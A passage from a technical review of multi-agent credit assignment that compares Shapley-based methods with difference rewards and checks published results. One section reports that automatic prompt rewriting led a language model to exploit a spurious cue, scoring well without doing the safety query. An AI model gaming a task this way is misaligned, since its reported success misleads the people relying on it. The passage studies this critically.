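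The third test was a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars. In its hardest version, SQDDPG avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes, COMA in 85.3% and MADDPG in 84.2%. In the easiest version, MADDPG was slightly ahead of SQDDPG, with 93.7% against 93.3%. The paper gives no error ranges for these figures, so the small differences are weak evidence for Shapley credit.

### Shapley Counterfactual Credits

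Li and colleagues criticised SQDDPG for assuming that agents act one after another, and returned to a single critic for the whole team. The critic f takes every agent's observation and action as input. To leave an agent out, the method replaces its action with a vector of zeros. Agent i's credit is then

$$\hat Q_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big[f(T_k\cup\{i\}) - f(T_k)\big]$$

where f(T) is the critic's prediction with zeros for the actions of everyone outside T. Each agent has its own small network, which learns to predict this credit from what the agent can observe. The agent then usually chooses the action with the highest predicted credit. The researchers settled on five samples, as described earlier.

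Li and colleagues compared their method's average win rates in StarCraft II with those of several other methods. VDN and QMIX, explained below, divide the team's value without using coalitions. QPD has the same kind of critic as their method but uses gradients to divide the critic's prediction.

| Units | VDN | QMIX | COMA | SQDDPG | QPD | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
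| 3 marines | 100 | 100 | 96 | 65 | 99 | 99 |
| 8 marines | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 100 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 85 | 90 | 15 | 2 | 72 | 60 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 69 | 67 | 3 | 1 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The new method was clearly best on the last two maps, where zealots have to shield the stalkers behind them, but it was 30 points behind QMIX on the map with the colossus. Li and colleagues say this is because every unit there should attack the enemy colossus first, so cooperation matters less. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it.

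They also compared the full method with a version that removed one agent's action at a time, without Shapley averaging. This comparison could show whether coalitions help. Averaging improved learning on both marine maps and made results more consistent, but gave no advantage on the map with two stalkers and three zealots. They ran this comparison only on the three easiest maps, so the large gains on the hard maps could come from the critic or another part of the method.

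### Coalitions that never played

Scoring coalitions with a central critic takes very little computation. With eight units and five sampled coalitions for each, a trainer needs at most 80 predictions per time step, because each marginal contribution compares two predictions. A computer can make them all together in a fraction of a second, without running another battle or returning the game to an earlier state.

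The accuracy of these predictions depends on the training data. In Li and colleagues' method, the critic learns from battles in which every living unit acts. Networks usually receive an action as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. A list of only zeros then means no action, which is different from the game's "stop" command. The critic has to extrapolate to such inputs because they never occurred in training.

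The training data cannot settle what these predictions should be. Take two units, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs for unit 2's action. Now change the critic Q to

$$\tilde Q(s,a^1,a^2) = Q(s,a^1,a^2) + g(a^1)\Big(1 - \sum_k x_k\Big)$$

where g is any function of unit 1's action. Whenever unit 2 acts, exactly one of its inputs is 1, so the bracket is zero and both critics make the same prediction. When zeros replace unit 2's action, the bracket is 1, and the second critic adds g. Both critics fit every real battle equally well, but they can disagree completely about which of unit 1's actions is best in a coalition without unit 2.

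Real networks tend to learn fairly smooth functions, so their extrapolations are unlikely to be as arbitrary as g. But no reward ever corrects a wrong extrapolation. Win rates don't show whether the coalition scores are right either, since a team can improve even if some of its credits are wrong. This problem is milder in COMA because its average includes only actions the agent could take, although some combinations may be rare.

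To estimate how the team would do without a unit, the critic leaves out that unit's action for one step but keeps its observations in the input. It then predicts what happens if everyone carries on as usual afterward. The unit is still on the battlefield, where it can draw enemy fire. The credit therefore measures the value of one action at one step, which suits training. Even a perfect critic would not show what the unit contributes to the whole battle, because that would require evaluating a team that lacks the unit from the start.

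A trainer could reduce the critic's extrapolation by having some units actually take a default action in some training battles. The critic would then learn from the outcomes of smaller coalitions, but the team would fight worse in those battles than the full team would have.

### Dividing value without coalitions

VDN (value-decomposition networks) and QMIX avoid coalitions altogether. Each agent has a network that gives a value Q to each of its own actions. VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of these:

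$$Q_{\text{team}} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_n$$

QMIX instead combines the agents' values with a learned function that depends on the situation. The function can take many shapes, but its output must never fall when one agent's value rises. In both methods, the joint action with the highest team value consists of each agent's own highest-valued action, so agents can choose separately. The trainer compares the predicted team value with the rewards that follow and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error.

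This division is implicit. Training doesn't involve removing an agent to measure its contribution, and the individual values only have to produce a good prediction for the team. In VDN, they add up to the team's predicted value, much as efficiency requires. But adding 2 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 2 from a teammate's changes neither the prediction nor any agent's choice of action. A useless agent can therefore have a high value, which means there is no null-player guarantee. In QMIX, the individual values don't have to add up to the team's predicted value.

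This may not matter for choosing actions, because an agent only has to compare its own actions with each other, not its share of the credit with a teammate's. VDN and QMIX did far better than SQDDPG on most of the StarCraft maps, which fits this view. A bigger limitation of VDN is that a sum cannot represent an action that is good only if a teammate does something specific at the same time.

### SHAQ and the Markov Shapley value

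Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, tried to give value factorisation a basis in the Shapley value. They define an agent's Markov Shapley value in situation s as

$$V_i^\phi(s) = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\Big[\max_{\pi_C} V^{\pi_{C\cup\{i\}}}(s) - \max_{\pi_C} V^{\pi_C}(s)\Big]$$

V is a coalition's long-run discounted reward, and the maximum means that agent i's teammates in C play as well as they can. Agent i then looks for the policy that maximizes its own value.

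The properties of this value depend on the strong assumption that, in any given situation, the same policy maximises the agent's contribution to every coalition. This rules out, for example, a case where a zealot does best to shield the stalkers if they fight and to retreat if they don't.

From this definition the researchers derive a learning rule that resembles Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and usually picks the best one. It reduces the error

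$$\Delta = R + \gamma\sum_i \max_{a} Q_i(s',a) - \sum_i \delta_i\,Q_i(s,a^i)$$

where R is the team's reward. The weight δ is 1 if the agent took the action it currently considers best. For other actions, δ is 1 plus a learned amount, averaged over ten sampled coalitions, that depends on the agent's Q and the average Q of the coalition's members. A higher weight pushes down the values of actions that agents try while exploring. If such an action would have had a value of 2.2 with a weight of 1, a weight of 1.1 lowers it to 2.

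With all weights set to 1, the rule becomes VDN. The coalitions affect only the weights on second-best actions, and the method never estimates what any coalition would earn. On one map with five marines against six, the learned weight settled at about 1.10. Fixing the weight at nearby values worked less well than learning it.

The derivation also implies that when every agent acts optimally, all of them get the same share of the team's value. Wang, Gu and colleagues call this "extremely fair" because it applies regardless of the agents' roles. In the three-agent team from earlier, an equal split would give the retriever, solver and checker 0.3 each, while their Shapley values are 0.20, 0.65 and 0.05.

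The equal shares come from an additional condition, not from the Shapley formula. This condition requires each agent's value to be a positive multiple of the team's value minus an offset. The offsets cannot be negative, and their sum with positive weights must be zero, so every offset must be zero. An agent's value can then be zero only if the team's value is zero, so a successful team cannot contain a null player. This contradicts the paper's claim that its theory handles such agents.

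#### Predators and StarCraft

The researchers tested SHAQ in a larger predator game, with eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two predators had to attack together to catch a prey, and each catch earned the team a reward of 10. If a predator attacked alone, the team received a penalty, and the researchers varied its size.

The penalty makes cooperation hard to discover. Suppose two predators are next to a prey, the penalty is 2, and the second predator attacks only 10% of the time early in training. If the first attacks, the team earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average. If it doesn't, the team earns 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. Each predator learns not to attack, although attacking together would be best.

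SHAQ solved the task at every penalty tested. VDN also did well, QMIX got noticeably worse at a penalty of 2, and COMA failed. The ranking depended partly on how long the agents explored. Weighted QMIX, a later version of QMIX, did poorly with a long exploration period but much better with a short one.

In the cases shown, predators that were closer to catching prey had higher learned credits. Two predators that caught a prey together had values of about 4.3 and 4.1. Two that stood next to a prey without attacking had 3.3 and 3.1, and two that were far from any prey had 2.8 and 2.5. The distant predators' values are well above zero, but they include rewards the predators might help to earn later.

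SHAQ had the highest median win rate on five of the six hard and very hard StarCraft II maps in the paper's main results. A version of weighted QMIX beat it on the sixth, where six hydralisks fight eight enemies. Each method was trained five times. The researchers also compared SHAQ with SQDDPG on three maps, and SQDDPG learned to win only on the simplest. They suggest SQDDPG needs too many samples to cope with different joining orders.

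These results are good evidence for SHAQ as a training method but much weaker evidence for Shapley credit, because SHAQ differs from VDN only in its weights for second-best actions.

### What became of these methods

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* keeps the explicit average over coalitions, while *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) replaces the Shapley value with the core. Another method, described in *Shapley Machine* (2025), uses learned models of the environment to simulate coalitions and estimate what they would earn, but models trained only on full teams have to extrapolate to smaller coalitions.

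*Shapley Machine* itself takes a different approach, partly because earlier Shapley algorithms were notoriously unstable. Instead of averaging marginal contributions, it learns values that are meant to satisfy the axioms. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, from November 2026, develops this idea for teams in which the trainer controls only some of the agents. Symmetry determines the structure of the agents' value functions. Linearity leads to a mixture of predictions that look different numbers of steps ahead. Efficiency leads to an individual reward for each agent:

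$$\phi_i(R) = R - \sum_{j\neq i}\big(V_j(s) - \gamma V_j(s')\big)$$

This is the team's reward minus the part that the other agents' values already account for.

In the paper's experiments, adding these rules to two existing algorithms sped up learning and improved cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. A variant that drops the efficiency rule, called the Banzhaf Machine, did better in some settings. This supports the earlier point that credits used for training don't have to add up to the team's total.

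The approach avoids the problem of scoring unseen coalitions because it doesn't score coalitions at all. It pairs each coalition with a number of steps to look ahead, and all of these predictions have the same expected value, that of the full team. As the equations stand, they also give every agent the same training signal. Adding agent i's own values to its individual reward gives

$$\phi_i(R) + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s) = R + \gamma\sum_j V_j(s') - \sum_j V_j(s)$$

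The right-hand side is the same for every agent. Looking several steps ahead only sums errors of this kind, so the result is still the same for every agent. The reported gains therefore probably come from better predictions of the team's reward, not from more accurate credit for each agent.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a language model instead of game theory to divide the reward. The model assesses each agent's actions and gives the agent a numerical share, which the trainer uses to update the agents' much smaller policy networks. The researchers report far better results than earlier methods on foraging and warehouse tasks. A language model can draw on general knowledge about which actions are useful, but its shares are judgments, made without any coalition having to play.

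In work on teams of language models, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* cites Li and colleagues' method as a precedent for its own proposal. SHARP, the masking method from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, is closer to difference rewards, which date from 25 years earlier.

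## Does an agent that maximises its share help the team?

Most of the methods in the previous section train each agent to raise its own credit. This helps the team only if actions that raise an agent's credit also raise the team's score. Difference rewards have this property, but Shapley shares do not, because they also depend on how well the agent would do in smaller coalitions.

### Specialists and generalists

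Suppose agent i can behave in different ways, and let v(S; x) be the score of a coalition S that includes i when i behaves in way x. The scores of coalitions without i do not depend on x. Agent i's difference reward is the full team's score minus the score without i, so if i switches from x to y, the second term cancels:

$$D_i(y) - D_i(x) = v(N;y) - v(N;x)$$

The agent gains exactly what the team gains. In the Shapley value, the scores without i also cancel, but every coalition that includes i remains:

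$$\phi_i(y)-\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\big[v(N;y)-v(N;x)\big] + \sum_{S \subsetneq N\setminus\{i\}} w(S)\big[v(S\cup\{i\};y)-v(S\cup\{i\};x)\big]$$

Here w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. The full team has a weight of only 1/n, so in a team of five, four fifths of the weight falls on smaller coalitions, even though only the full team answers real questions.

Even in a team of two, maximising an agent's own share can conflict with helping the team. Agent i can spend its limited time either finding documents for its teammate (specialising) or working out its own answer (generalising). Working alone, the teammate scores 0.3.

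| Agent i's choice | i alone | Full team | i's Shapley share | Teammate's Shapley share | i's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | 0 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Generalise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

A specialist adds nothing when it joins first and 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 when it joins second, so its Shapley share is the average, 0.35. A generalist adds 0.8 when it joins first and 0.4 when it joins second, so its share is 0.60. An agent that maximises its Shapley share therefore becomes a generalist, which makes the team's value 0.3 lower than if it had specialised. Its teammate's share falls by 0.55, although the teammate's behaviour has not changed. With a difference reward, the agent would specialise.

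The Shapley value is a reasonable description here, since a generalist is worth more to a coalition formed at random. But it is a poor training target, because the team that actually runs is not a random coalition.

The conflict disappears if the behaviour that is best for the full team is also best in every smaller coalition. SHAQ, the value-factorisation method described earlier, assumes something close to this. The conflict also disappears if agent i's choice affects only the full team's score, because its share then changes by 1/n of the team's gain or loss. Otherwise the outcome depends on how much the choice changes each coalition's score. In the example, agent i would specialise if doing so lowered its solo score by less than 0.3, the amount the team gains.

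The guarantee for difference rewards has limits too. It covers only a change by one agent while the others stay the same, and it fails if the agent can influence the score computed without it, as in the masked runs discussed earlier. A shared reward is just as well aligned, so the reason to prefer a difference reward is its lower noise.

### When effort has a cost

Even a fixed fraction of the team's score is a well-aligned reward if agents lose nothing by working. That changes if a trainer penalises each agent for the text it writes, or if different companies pay to run their own agents. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that such teams have a free-rider problem that no division of their output can solve.

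*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that efficient effort is never a Nash equilibrium when pay depends only on total output and the payments add up to exactly that output. Efficient effort maximises output minus everyone's effort costs, and a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that two or more agents each choose a level of effort, which nobody can observe, and that efficient effort requires some work from every agent. Output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, with constant or diminishing returns. Each agent cares about its pay minus the cost of its effort, which rises at a constant or increasing rate.

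For example, suppose two agents each produce one unit of output per unit of effort, and effort *a* costs an agent *a*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per agent, which produces 2 units of output at a total cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. If the agents split output equally, each earns only half a unit for an extra unit of effort, so each stops at an effort of 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75.

No other split works either. At the efficient level of effort, an agent's last bit of effort costs exactly what it adds to output, so the agent's pay has to rise by that full amount. This can't hold for every agent at once, because each would need to receive all of the last unit of output.

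This argument assumes that pay varies smoothly with output. Border also covers rules with sudden jumps. If output drops slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to make slacking unattractive. Total pay would have to fall by roughly n times the lost output, but a rule that divides output exactly can cut total pay only by the amount lost.

Efficient effort becomes possible if some of the output can be withheld from the agents. In the example, each agent could receive 0.8 if output reaches 2, leaving 0.4 undistributed, and nothing otherwise. Full effort then earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and slacking earns nothing. The scheme has a second, worse equilibrium in which nobody works, because one agent would have to bear a cost of 2 to reach the target alone. Holmstrom concluded that an outside principal is useful for running schemes that don't balance the budget. In training,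 the developer can already fill that role, since credits don't have to add up to the team's score.

The theorem does not directly cover Shapley shares, because they depend on the scores of coalitions as well as on total output. In the example above, each agent's Shapley value is its own output, and both agents work efficiently, but only because neither agent needs the other.

The checker C in the original three-agent team does need a teammate. Suppose a real check takes C effort equivalent to 0.07 of team accuracy. The check raises accuracy by 0.1, so it is worthwhile. But the Shapley value gives half of that gain to the solver and only 0.05 to C, so C would skip the check. C's difference reward is the full 0.1, which outweighs the effort.

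### What Shapley division buys

The Shapley value does offer a form of stability. Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, asked whether one can assign a single number P to every game so that the players' marginal contributions to P, rather than to v, add up to the team's score. They proved that exactly one such function exists, and that the resulting contributions are the Shapley values. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the formula, which starts from P = 0 for the empty team:

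$$P(N) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[v(N) + \sum_{i\in N} P(N\setminus\{i\})\Big]$$

In the three-agent team, P is 0.60 for A and B together, 0.45 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. For the full team, P is (0.9 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0)/3 = 0.65. Removing C lowers P to 0.60, and the difference of 0.05 is C's Shapley value.

A Shapley share is therefore a leave-one-out credit calculated from P instead of v. Agents that maximise their Shapley shares raise P, whether or not the team's score rises. In the earlier example, P rises from 0.65 to 0.90 when agent i generalises, while the team's score falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

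Games with such a common function are called potential games. If the agents have a finite number of options and change their behaviour one at a time, each improvement raises P, so they can never return to an earlier combination of choices and must eventually reach an equilibrium. Difference rewards also create a potential game, with the team's score as the potential.

In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) studied games in which agents choose among resources, such as network links or facilities, and a rule divides what each resource produces among the agents who chose it. A rule guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium in every such game only if it is equivalent to a Shapley value, possibly with unequal weights and possibly calculated from substitutes for the resources' true values. If the rule must also distribute exactly what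 each resource produces, it must use the true values. Equal division does not guarantee an equilibrium in general.

A rule that balances the budget, dividing the team's value exactly among the agents, may not lead them to the best outcome for the team. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) proved that no such rule can guarantee that this outcome is an equilibrium if the rule uses only local information and works at any scale. They also show that the limitation disappears if payoffs can depend on a state added to the game. Difference rewards avoid the limitation by not balancing the budget.

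Suppose two retrievers each choose an archive to search, and a second search of the same archive finds nothing new. The main archive is worth 1.0 and a smaller one 0.4. With Shapley shares, both retrievers search the main archive and get 0.5 each, because a retriever that moved to the smaller one would get only 0.4. The team gets 1.0 when it could have had 1.4. With difference rewards, each retriever gets a reward of 0 when both search the same archive, so one moves to the smaller archive.

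Difference rewards can also leave a team stuck. Suppose the first retriever can search either the main archive, worth 1, or a nearly useless one worth 0.1, and the second can search either the main archive or an alternative worth 0.9. If the first is searching the useless archive and the second is searching the main one, neither gains from moving, and the team stays at 1.1. With Shapley shares, the first retriever moves to the main archive because it would receive half that archive's value. The second then moves to the alternative, and the team reaches its maximum of 1.9.

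*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) proves that, in general, rules for problems like these that improve the worst equilibrium make the best one worse, and vice versa. In one setting in *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019), a rule designed for the worst case performed 1.17 times better in that case than the Shapley value and 1.45 times better than difference rewards. The Shapley value therefore had a better worst case there than difference rewards, even though only difference rewards guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium.

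The Shapley value's stability also depends on the setting. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), a standard rule based on it may have no pure-strategy equilibrium if a budget limits payments and agents have private costs of taking part.

### Getting paid twice

An owner who can decide how many agents to enter can also raise its share by entering copies. Suppose any one agent can do the whole job, so every coalition except the empty one scores 1. Two rival owners with one agent each get 1/2. If one owner adds an identical copy of its agent, each of the three agents gets 1/3, so that owner gets 2/3, although the team's score is still 1.

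In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) studied this manipulation in submodular games, where an agent never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They call a rule replication-robust if an owner's copies together never earn more than the original agent did. The example shows that the Shapley value is not replication-robust.

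| Identical agents the owner enters against one rival | Owner's Shapley share | Owner's Banzhaf credit | Owner's leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

Only the first copy to join adds anything, and with more copies, one is more likely to join early. This raises the copies' combined share in a submodular game, where early arrivals add the most. Duplicating the retriever in the earlier example lowered their combined share, because the retriever's documents were useless until the solver arrived.

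Under the Banzhaf value, an agent and a single copy of it together receive the same credit the agent would have received alone. Leave-one-out gives both copies zero, which removes the incentive to duplicate but also leaves a legitimate backup without credit. The Owen value could treat each owner's agents as a group, but only if the developer knows who owns which agent.

Han and colleagues assume that a copy of an agent adds nothing to the team. But two copies of a language model often give different answers, so a second copy may help a team that votes or checks its work. A robust rule therefore has to distinguish useful repetition from padding, which requires measuring what the second copy adds.

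### Language models that bargain over payments

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets self-interested language-model agents negotiate their own payments. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and offers or requests a payment accordingly. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate how to divide the total.

In a simple test, one agent had to pull a lever and lose 1 so that the other could leave through a door and collect 10. Neither can earn the joint gain of 9 alone, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent at the door owes its partner 5.5. Agents without negotiation consistently failed, while agents using the full method cooperated and split the gain roughly according to the Shapley value. The dilemma was weaker than it sounds because, in the published payoffs, both agents also lose 1 if both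 go to the door. An agent whose partner is at the door therefore loses nothing extra by pulling the lever.

The second test was a battle in which four heroes had ten turns to defeat a boss. A hero earned 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks, so heroes had a reason to leave the support work to others. They mostly did so with ordinary negotiation, but with Shapley-Coop they took turns drawing attacks. The published damage figures add up to enough for a win in eight of nine battles with Shapley-Coop and in none with ordinary negotiation.

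This is encouraging evidence that payments between agents can help them cooperate. It is much weaker evidence for the Shapley value, partly because the method doesn't calculate one. Its formula averages over all coalitions but uses the same number for each, the team's reward minus the estimated reward without the agent, so the average is the leave-one-out credit. The prompts also asked agents to think about their effects on others, which could have improved cooperation by itself.

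Hua and colleagues report that the final payments in the battles closely matched the expected shares, with an average gap of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.4 for a version without the reasoning after the task. However, paying every hero 25% would have left a gap of only 2.0. The expected shares match each hero's share of the total points of damage, healing and absorbed attacks, averaged over three battles, and are not Shapley values.

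In the third test, six agents with roles in a software company divided the reward for two small programs. The researchers compared each agent's share with a range from a formula based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and got 25% of the reward, below the formula's range of 31% to 47%. The chief technology officer also got 25%, against a range of 5% to 12%. On the second program, four of the six shares fell within their ranges. While negotiating, the programmer asked for up to 40%, arguing that "Without me, no app exists". Several agents could make that argument at once, and leave-one-out credit gives no way to decide between them.

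### Do language models follow their private incentives?

This matters for language models only if they act on their own payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether they do with a text game based on Holmstrom's problem. Two agents each choose an option, and one of each agent's options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a query cost and giving up a local task worth 0.35, and it can then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 if its own final choice is right, and another 0.50 if both agents' choices are.

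At the standard query cost of 0.10, both agents get 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. There is one equilibrium where both agents query and another where neither does, but an agent gets more on average by querying only if its partner is more than 90% likely to query too.

The conflict is stronger when the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30. At a cost of 0.20, two agents that query get 0.45 each. Either could raise its own payoff to 0.50 by doing the local task instead, but this would cut their combined payoff from 0.90 to 0.30. Under a difference reward based on the combined payoff, the agent would lose 0.60 by switching.

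To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queried, and varied the query cost and the tested model's share of the payoff from team success. A model that maximised its own payoff would query when its share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost. Each of the five models made 3,015 decisions, and three followed this prediction closely.

| Model | Average error in the switching point | Queries just below it | Queries exactly at it | Queries just above it |
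|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable queried in 97.9% of the cases where querying lowered its own net payoff, and Opus did so in 46.3%, even though Opus's switching point was accurate. All five models answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so arithmetic errors do not explain these queries. The models' explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the partner from an unsafe choice.

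A model's behaviour with a scripted partner did not always carry over to the full game. When both agents were copies of Fable, they queried 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and the team never succeeded at any cost level. Sol queried 98.9% of the time at 0.15 and 70.0% at 0.30, which is well above the cost at which a selfish agent with an equal share would have stopped. At 0.40 it almost never queried. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will ignore a badly designed share, or that it will exploit one.

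Malenfant also used GEPA, an automatic method for rewriting prompts, to raise the game's overall score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The most attractive option had always been unsafe, and the new prompts had the model pick the second most attractive. Success fell to 12.5% when attractiveness no longer determined which option was unsafe, and to zero when the least attractive option was the unsafe one.

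An alternative method, CREDIT, rewards queries for what they change. It creates versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays each version with a query and with the best local action. The query's credit is its smallest gain across the versions, after costs, with a minimum of zero. This is much like a difference reward that uses the agent's best alternative as the reference state. With CREDIT, Muse queried and succeeded every time in all three variants of the game. In the original game, the much smaller OLMo-7B succeeded 42.2% of the time with CREDIT and 2.9% with GEPA.

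CREDIT changed the training cases as well as the credit, so the lookalike cases may explain part of the improvement. It also didn't teach the models to query only when querying was useful. In the variant where the least attractive option was unsafe, Opus queried every time, although no query led to a better result than the best replay without one.

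## Does it improve teams of language models in training?

Most studies that train teams of language models use GRPO or a close variant. Whether assigning credit to each agent helps therefore depends partly on how GRPO uses rewards.

### Where credit enters GRPO

As described earlier, GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same question. It then divides by the standard deviation:

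$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In the earlier example with 12 right rollouts out of 16, this turns the advantages of 0.25 and −0.75 into 0.58 and −1.73. To use per-agent credit, the trainer gives each agent its own R and normalises it separately.

Because of this normalisation, credit assignment has no effect if it only subtracts the same number from every reward in the group or multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Subtraction lowers the mean by that number, and multiplication scales the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. If the checker C always received one eighteenth of the team's score, GRPO would train it exactly as if it had received the whole score.

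Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, used this cancellation to save computation. They trained one model to work with three others whose weights stayed fixed, and defined the model's worth to the team as its Shapley value. They then replaced the Shapley value with leave-one-out credit, which is the team's score minus the average score the other three would get on the same question. That average is the same for every rollout on the question, so GRPO cancels it, and the method can use the plain team score as its reward.

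Across eight tasks, the team's average score still rose by 4.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the models collaborated, and beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 3.6 points. One alternative was to train the model on whether its own answers were right. In one case, this raised its solo score by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6. These results are good evidence for rewarding the team's result, but they don't show whether dividing that reward would help. Under GRPO, dividing the reward can help only if an agent's credit varies between rollouts of the same question in a way that the team's score does not.

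### SHARP

SHARP, the masking method from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, meets this requirement. A planner splits a question into subtasks and hands them to workers that search the web or run code. All of them are the same model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, with different prompts. Each agent's reward has three parts:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = 0.9\,R_{\text{team}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{credit}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

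Every agent receives the team reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The tool reward measures how many of the agent's tool calls were valid. A worker's credit is the score of the run minus the score of the same run with that worker masked.

Suppose two workers make only valid tool calls and the team's answer is right. If masking the first worker makes the answer wrong, that worker's reward is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. If masking the second changes nothing, its reward is 1.0, so it still gets more than half of what the first gets despite contributing nothing to the answer. When the team's answer is wrong, a worker gets 0.1 if masking it makes no difference and −0.8 if masking it fixes the answer.

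The planner's credit is

$$R_{\text{credit}}^{\text{planner}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \max(\text{credit}_m,\, 0)$$

where M is the set of workers in the run and λ is a scaling factor. The average discourages the planner from calling workers it doesn't need, because each redundant call dilutes the credit from the useful ones. But the formula also pays the planner more when it would have failed without help. If the planner already knows the answer, masking the worker changes nothing and the planner gets no bonus.

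#### What masking does in practice

Two published examples show that the planner writes a new final answer after a worker's report is masked. In one, the question was what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The worker found the figure, 92%, and the team answered correctly. With the report masked, the planner detected that the tool's response was missing and answered 85% from memory. The worker therefore got full credit.

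The other question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker accurately reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the team gave that as its answer. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the answer key, so the paper presents the worker as an example of a harmful one. Credit is based on the answer key, even where the key is less accurate than the worker.

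The examples also show why a single masked run is a noisy measurement. Suppose the planner answers a question correctly half the time, with or without a worker's report. In half of all runs, one of the two answers will be correct and the other wrong purely by chance. SHARP would rate the worker as useful in a quarter of runs and harmful in another quarter.

#### The Shapley label

The paper gives the full Shapley formula, calls it computationally intractable for this purpose, and instead computes one leave-one-out difference per worker. With four workers, that takes four masked runs, while the Shapley value would need a score for all 16 combinations of workers, even with the planner always present. The two methods can assign considerably different credit, for example when two workers find the same fact.

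*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* both repeat the label, listing SHARP among methods that apply Shapley-based credit. Leave-one-out credit may well be the better choice for training, since it can match the team's interests where Shapley shares do not. However, the fairness axioms don't justify SHARP's credit, and its results are not evidence about Shapley values.

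#### Results

The researchers trained the team on 5,975 MuSiQue questions, which require linking several facts, and tested it on four benchmarks. MATPO, the best shared-reward baseline, also trains one model as both planner and workers.

| Benchmark | Single agent trained with GRPO | MATPO (shared reward) | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
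| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| **Average** | **27.89** | **30.81** | **32.56** |

SHARP's average is 1.75 points above MATPO's, and more than half of that comes from MuSiQue, the only benchmark with training questions. The MuSiQue test set has 200 questions, so SHARP's 3.76-point lead there is a difference of seven or eight questions. On FRAMES the two methods score almost the same.

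The abstract gives much larger figures, improvements of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. Both are relative increases over an average of several baselines. The single-agent average, 26.33, combines the GRPO-trained agent with an untrained one, and the method's score of 32.56 is 23.66% higher. The multi-agent average, 28.55, covers MATPO, two other trained systems and an untrained planner with workers. The relative improvement over MATPO alone is 5.7%. The paper also reports a gain of 14.41 points over a single agent on MuSiQue, but that agent was untrained, and the gain over the trained one is 4.83 points.

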